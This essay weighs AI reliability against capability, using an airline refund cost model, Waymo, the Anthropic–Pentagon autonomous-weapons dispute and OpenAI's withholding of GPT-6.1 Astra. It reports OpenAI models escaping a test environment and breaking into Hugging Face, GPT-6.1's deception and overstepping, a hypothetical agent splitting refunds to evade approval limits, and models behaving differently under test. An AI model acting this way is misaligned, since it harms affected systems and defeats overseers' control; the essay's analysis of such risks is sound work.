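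Suppose the airline is choosing between two models to handle its 10,000 refund requests a month. The more capable model succeeds at 98% of them, and its failures follow no pattern. The steadier model succeeds at about 90%. It fails on every request for a ticket the customer has already changed, which is one request in ten, and on one in 1,000 of the others. Software can recognise changed tickets from the booking record and send those requests to staff.

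Each request that the agent handles correctly saves $5 of staff time. A request that goes to staff saves nothing, and for simplicity staff make no mistakes. The monthly value of an agent is then:

successes × $5 − uncaught failures × loss per failure − answers checked × cost per check

With no checks, if each success is worth $5 and each failure loses $200 on average, the more capable model succeeds at 9,800 requests a month and fails at 200, so it is worth 9,800 × $5 − 200 × $200, or $9,000 a month. The steadier model handles 9,000 requests and fails at nine, so it is worth 8,991 × $5 − 9 × $200, or about $43,200 a month.

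The result depends on the loss per failure and on how answers are checked. In this table, a staff check takes two minutes, costs $1, and catches 90% of errors. A checking program costs one cent per answer and catches 99%. Staff redo every request that fails a check.

| Situation | More capable model | Steadier model |
|---|---|---|
| No checks, $200 lost per failure | $9,000 | $43,200 |
| No checks, $10 lost per failure | $47,000 | $44,900 |
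| Staff check every answer, $200 lost per uncaught failure | $35,000 | $35,800 |
| A program checks every answer, $200 lost per uncaught failure | $48,500 | $44,800 |

Without checks, the two models are equally valuable when a failure costs about $21. When failures cost less, the more capable model is the better choice because it handles more requests. It is also better when a cheap program catches almost all the errors. When failures are expensive and only people can check the answers, the steadier model is better, and the airline does best if staff don't check its answers.

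The steadier model's advantage also depends on the airline knowing that it handles changed tickets badly. If the airline let it attempt those too, it would fail about 1,000 times a month and cost the airline roughly $157,000. The filter must catch at least 83% of changed tickets for the steadier model to stay ahead of the more capable one when neither has checks.

Whichever model comes out ahead, it still has to meet the airline's limit on wrong payments.

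### Whether enough capability makes a model reliable

The most direct objection to the whole argument is that the airline can wait for better models. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a perfect model but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They add that models will probably remain imperfect on benchmarks, because researchers keep designing harder ones.

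Their second point is weaker for deployers than for researchers, because a deployer's task, such as handling refund requests, doesn't get harder when a laboratory publishes a new test. On a fixed task, a model may eventually fail so rarely that nobody needs to know the pattern of its failures. But many companies will keep giving their agents harder work as models improve, and they will not reach that point.

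People disagree about how soon a model could become reliable enough on a fixed task. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the failure rate on refunds halved at the same pace, an agent that now succeeds 98% of the time would reach 99.9% in about 16 months. But the airline shouldn't plan on that pace, because models that can do very long tasks still fail some very easy ones, and accuracy has risen faster than reliability in Princeton's tests.

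Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton concede that a straight line through their early results would put agents at 100% reliability in three years. They reject that forecast because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach the rates they consider necessary, but say this remains to be seen.

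Another version of the objection is that AI systems can check each other's work. Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if a small team could build a reliable shopping agent that was slow and expensive because it triple-checked everything. He said that would be "super convincing", but in 2025 he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could achieve it. A reader of Witkin's essay later pointed to the software industry, where people catch one another's mistakes through testing and review. Different models could do this testing and review, and their speed might compensate for their being less skilled than the best people.

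As with voting, this works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. The airline can measure how well it works by comparing the error rates before and after the AI checks.

### Where answers are cheap to check

Unreliable systems can be very useful when checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in its language. Suppose an AI system finds a valid proof on only one attempt in 100, and each attempt costs $10. A proof then costs $1,000 on average, and the 99 failures do no harm because the proof assistant rejects them. In that setting, a rise in the success rate from 0 to 1% is worth far more than any gain in consistency. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, but only once.

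Coding assistants benefit in the same way, since programmers can test changes before accepting them. Narayanan and Kapoor's "discount" already covers such tools, so the objection narrows their argument more than it contradicts it.

Easy checks often cover only part of what matters, however. Witkin cites a benchmark of 200 programming tasks based on real security vulnerabilities. The best system, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Fable 5, produced working code for 72.6% of the tasks but secure code for only 29%. So at least 43% of its solutions were insecure but would have passed a test that checked only whether the code worked. The researchers chose tasks in which security mistakes are likely, so this share is probably lower for ordinary code. A company that relies on automatic tests should still ask which serious failures those tests can't detect.

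### Where the human alternative is worse

Waiting for a more reliable system also delays the benefits of deployment. Waymo estimates that its cars had about 845 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until they could handle every closed lane and school bus, the public would have lost most of that benefit.

The same can apply to refunds. If the airline's staff make three wrong payments per 10,000 requests and a new agent makes two, the agent is an improvement even though it exceeds the limit of one. Waiting six months for a better agent would mean about six more wrong payments, as well as slower replies to 60,000 customers. Deployers need a reason to set a limit stricter than the staff's record, such as the risk that one fault in the agent affects many customers at once.

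For some people, the alternative to an unreliable AI system is no help, or help that has already failed. A freelancer in the United States told Anthropic's interviewer that Claude had pieced together their medical history, which led to a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. Such stories show what people could lose if deployers wait for more reliable systems, but not how many others received a convincing wrong diagnosis from AI.

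Nobody can know whether a system is better than the alternative without measuring how often and how badly each one fails. Waymo can argue that its cars are safer than human drivers because it has crash rates for both. The harm done by delaying deployment is therefore a good reason not to demand near-perfection from every system, but it does little to justify skipping the tests.

### Where variety is useful

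Consistency can also conflict with useful variety, even outside brainstorming tools. Rabanser and colleagues point out that training a model towards one way of solving a problem may make it explore less, find fewer new strategies and cope less well with unfamiliar situations. An agent that knows several ways to reach a result may also get round an obstacle that would stop an agent with a fixed plan.

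One proposal is for agents to try different strategies during development and then follow a fixed plan once deployed. If variety is still useful after deployment, a deployer can give consistency less weight.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon on autonomous weapons

Whether a model was reliable enough for one particular use became a national dispute in early 2026. Anthropic had an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

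On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Amodei did not oppose them in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical for national defence. He had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds.

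The government's public response was mostly about who should decide. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Department had "no interest" in using AI for either purpose, Breaking Defense reports. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Department insisted that no supplier could "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses and putting troops at risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but said other suppliers had never raised them.

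On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. In August the California court ruled that the measures unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the Department remained free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it stopped performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

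The courts were deciding what the government could do to Anthropic, so their rulings don't settle whether Claude was reliable enough. The case for caution is strong because a fully autonomous weapon removes the person who would check each decision, and a wrong decision can kill people. But the military knows its operations better than a supplier does, and refusing a useful system can also lead to deaths.

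Amodei's statement does not give a failure rate, a set of operating conditions or a threshold at which his answer would change. A system that shoots down missiles over open sea might have to meet a very different standard from one that picks targets in a city. There was also little public evidence from use. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that no frontier model was publicly known to be operating inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic could not have collected that evidence without the Department's help, because it had no direct view of how the Department used Claude and no technical means of enforcing its restrictions.

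## Whether frontier developers should put reliability before capability

An airline can make an imperfect model safe enough by limiting it to handling refunds. The developer that builds the model doesn't have that option, because it sells one system to people who will use it for almost anything. The developer has to decide how much research effort to put into reliability rather than capability, and whether to hold back a stronger model.

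"Reliability first" can mean three different policies for a laboratory:

- Shift funding: the laboratory keeps building and releasing stronger models, but moves researchers and computing power to reliability.
- Set release thresholds: it keeps building stronger models, but releases only those that meet written limits.
- Pause capability work: it stops training stronger models, either for a fixed time or until it has met a condition.

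OpenAI did some of each in the second half of 2026.

### The case for holding back

Suppose a billion people each send a model one request a day, and one request in a million ends in a serious failure. That makes 1,000 serious failures a day. At the same rate, the airline with its 10,000 requests a month would have one about every eight years. The laboratory would need three million trials without a serious failure to show, by the rule of three, that the rate is no higher than one in a million. The failures may also come all at once, as with Waymo's fleet.

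Reliance on AI is also hard to reverse. The online essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* compares it to Ireland's reliance on the potato before the blight. People adopt something because it works, build on it, and learn how it fails once they can no longer do without it. AI systems increasingly use one another's output. The essay concludes that a safety technique that works in most situations will eventually fail, because AI will encounter every situation. Its historical examples are all disasters, though, and people depend on many things that have not collapsed. One reader replied that human drivers and self-driving cars already reach very high reliability, but added that a driving failure kills a few people, not billions.

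The ability to foresee failures has not kept up with this reliance. In the Princeton tests, the agents' accuracy rose steeply, but on open-ended tasks their confidence did not distinguish successes from failures any better than before.

Competition gives laboratories a reason to focus on peak scores, which customers can easily compare. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI described its Astra model as "state-of-the-art" in computer use, software engineering and several other fields. Waymo, by contrast, had to make its cars reliable in a small area before it could put them on the road, and only then did it get the data to make them more capable, as Skorburg (2026) points out in *Will AI Harm Us?*.

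### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A release threshold would not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during internal testing.

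OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks. OpenAI says it held back a larger training run until 28 August while it set stricter safety and security requirements. It also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to SmarterX, this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

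GPT-6 Astra came out in September. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). By then OpenAI also had an evaluation of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The results could block a model even from internal use.

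On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray reports that it showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks.

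Persistence and overstepping are probably connected. If the airline's payment tool rejects a refund of $800, a persistent agent might split it into two payments of $400. The agent completes more requests this way, but it breaks the rule that a supervisor must approve anything above $500. A laboratory that ranked its models only by tasks completed could easily have preferred GPT-6.1.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that model replaced GPT-6.1, the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI by about a month. The newer model still came first in Google DeepMind's test of easy questions. A laboratory can evidently hold back a model in a competitive market when it expects a better one soon. The case is weaker evidence of what a laboratory would do if the repair took a year. Outsiders also can't learn much from "the bar" without a failure rate, and it may have changed, since OpenAI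 had tightened its requirements over the summer.

On 18 November, OpenAI set out its requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it runs models in isolated environments. When employees start to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives more detail on the research stage. Models are trained without an internet connection, and software automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

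Isolation and emergency stops limit the harm a failure does, but they don't make failures rarer. A stop within 35 seconds helps only after a person or program has noticed the problem, and OpenAI's target in August for noticing one was 30 minutes.

A company that sets its own reliability standard and tests its own models has an obvious reason to pass them. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, or use good scores to justify releasing a system too early. Outside checks would help. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

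### Doubts among staff

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies doubt their strongest models can be released safely. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

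OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and nobody has published a count of the employees who share these doubts. A few employees have spoken openly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

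Staff are debating whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use. With far fewer users, a rare failure would happen less often. But as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July break-in began inside a laboratory, and an internal model may do more sensitive work than a public one.

Good test results are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

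### Reliable pursuit of the wrong goals

Reliability makes a system better at whatever it does, even if its goals are harmful, as Rabanser and colleagues concede. Consistent harm is at least easier to find. If an agent steers every customer away from refunds, an auditor will see it in the first few conversations. If it does so in one conversation in 1,000, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But this advantage disappears if the agent misbehaves only in situations that testers don't create, such as when it controls real money.

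The objection is therefore strongest against a funding shift that covers only consistency and robustness. A release threshold can also cover alignment, as OpenAI's did when GPT-6.1 failed it on deception and overstepping.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argue that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If they are right, laboratories need to be able to both trust a system's goals and predict what it will do.

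### Whether anyone can write the specification

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. He thought people worried about human extinction were making a serious mistake by rejecting these practices. In 2022 he called for a detailed specification of how AI should behave, with hundreds of pages on particular uses and acceptable error rates.

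Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He describes their method roughly as follows:

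1. Establish exactly what the device must do, and in what conditions.
2. Understand it well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts.
3. Run tests that produce detailed measurements, and compare these with the calculations to find anything the engineers have missed.
4. Test the whole device in realistic conditions wherever possible.

Byrnes argues that AGI fails at the first step, which is specifying what the system should do. Suppose someone wants an AGI to start and run a company as successful as Amazon. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for that in 1994, because businesses such as cloud computing didn't exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of, so nobody could list the correct actions in advance.

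Byrnes still thinks AGI developers need rigorous engineering. AGIs will have to behave acceptably the first time they have a chance to seize lasting power, just as the sensor had to work the first time it reached the sun's atmosphere. He considers rigorous engineering the bare minimum for that, and says nobody knows how to do it yet. He directs this criticism at OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI.

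Byrnes argues that specifying what a system must not do is not enough, because a capable system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions that it follows to the letter. If it instead follows their spirit, "don't do bad things" works as well as 300 pages of rules, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will follow the spirit of either.

Some readers of his essay were more optimistic. One recommended a method from industrial safety in which engineers specify the unwanted outcomes and the states of the system that could lead to them, without describing every correct action. Another suggested making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks first. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track. A car that is 99.99% reliable there may still fail in cold rain, and engineers can extrapolate from the track to the rain only if they understand why the car works.

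A third reader noted that a data centre would run many copies of an AI system, so the copies that behave well might catch the few that don't, provided the copies don't all make the same mistakes.

Byrnes's argument applies much less to an agent with a narrow job, such as handling refunds, than to a model meant to run companies or do open-ended research. A release threshold for such a model can cover known kinds of failure, but passing it is weak evidence of how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

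OpenAI accepts part of this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision. The company argues that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. It describes turning these into full safety cases as an aspiration. Each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

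### Dependence and larger failures

A more reliable system gets more important work, so its eventual failure may do more damage. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turn this into an argument against safety measures. Suppose a rock climber is certain to fall, and four feet up she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety measures may work the same way. If a disastrous failure is certain, and more powerful AI will make it worse, then measures that postpone the failure increase the damage.

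Whether postponing a failure does harm depends largely on whether the later failure is certain. Suppose an early failure would do one unit of damage and a late one ten. Postponement is harmful if the late failure is certain, but safety measures that cut its chance to below 10% reduce the expected damage.

If the damage from a failure doubles every year, the chance of failure must more than halve every year for the expected damage to fall. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that quickly. They expect each further improvement to be harder than the last, and safety also depends on fallible people to write the rules and program the safeguards.

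Their argument applies mainly to measures that let development continue, as chalk lets the climber keep climbing. A pause keeps her where she is. If the laboratory enforces it, a release threshold does the same for the public, although the laboratory's internal models keep getting more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues also consider measures that soften the fall. A reader of *AI demands unprecedented reliability* gave the example of nuclear reactors with a specially shaped floor that spreads out melted fuel and stops the reaction when every other defence has failed. The reader suggested that AI developers should likewise assume containment will sometimes fail and have a simple backup, such as a register of large computing clusters and a way to disconnect them.

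Skorburg makes a related argument that unreliability temporarily limits the risk of an AI takeover. To take over, AI systems would have to carry out long plans without being caught, and they are not yet reliable enough. He therefore worries less about a sudden takeover than about what will happen as reliability improves, when companies and governments will rebuild their work around AI and may be unable to go back.

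Unreliability hinders only plans that require many successes in a row, as in pass^k. A cyberattack may need just one success in many attempts, as in pass@k, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were reliable enough for that. Unreliable systems can also do harm by accident. Skorburg himself thinks a recoverable catastrophe is likely, perhaps from unreliable agents connected to weapons or infrastructure. Keeping AI unreliable is therefore a poor safety policy, but laboratories and their customers need to watch how dependent they become on AI as it improves.

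### Separating reliability from capability research

Moving money to reliability may not slow progress in capability. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. It then has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 minutes. If researchers halve the error rate, the agent has the same chance of finishing a task of about 138 minutes. The improvement in reliability has doubled the agent's time horizon, which counts as a gain in capability.

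Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted by Cappelen and colleagues, says safety and general capability are often "hard to disentangle". In 2024 he and others published *Safetywashing*, a study of how closely scores on safety benchmarks tracked models' general capability. On many benchmarks, the scores tracked it so closely that a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. He and his co-authors recommended safety benchmarks that measure something other than general capability.

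The Princeton group later designed reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, with mixed success. The overall predictability score still follows accuracy closely, so a laboratory could raise it considerably just by building a more accurate model.

Some reliability work is easier to separate from capability work. A model that better recognises when it is likely to fail can hand over those tasks without being able to do any new ones. Better monitoring and tighter permissions limit harm without making the model more capable. Consistency and discrimination have improved little so far, so it makes sense to spend more on them. GPT-6.1 was better at finishing tasks but not safe enough to release, which shows that capability can improve without a matching improvement in conduct.

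The overlap between reliability and capability is a problem for people who want to put reliability first because they think capability is growing dangerously fast. For them, a shift in funding can't replace a threshold or a pause. People who put reliability first because they want AI to be useful would welcome the extra capability.

### When one laboratory waits alone

A laboratory that holds back may lose ground to one that doesn't. Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Two laboratories might both prefer that both slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. Yet Axios reports that AI executives increasingly say they can't safely slow down alone.

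The three policies differ in how much they depend on what rivals do. A laboratory can shift some of its budget to reliability on its own, and customers who want dependable agents may reward it. It can also survive a short delay like the one over GPT-6.1. An open-ended pause is much harder to sustain alone, and it wouldn't stop less careful competitors from releasing equally powerful models.

OpenAI's framework permits adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI. The exception is understandable, because holding back does less good once a similar system is available elsewhere. But if every laboratory kept such an exception, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their limits.

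Pachocki has therefore called for industry-wide limits and proposed perplexity as a shared measure, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Under OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, laboratories would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed limit on capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would be how well people can monitor the model, but that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass it.

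Perplexity could help determine when a laboratory must stop for a check, but it doesn't measure reliability. Reinforcement learning can also make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, and those other tests would have to detect such gains.

Rival companies and governments would also have to agree, and someone would have to check that they complied. Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, says in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) that he would love to see a global agreement but finds it hard to imagine in the current political climate. He contrasts the Paris Agreement on climate change, which has missed its 1.5-degree goal, with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He says the protocol succeeded where there was a clear alternative and action cost much less.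 A laboratory that gives up a stronger model has no equally powerful alternative to sell.
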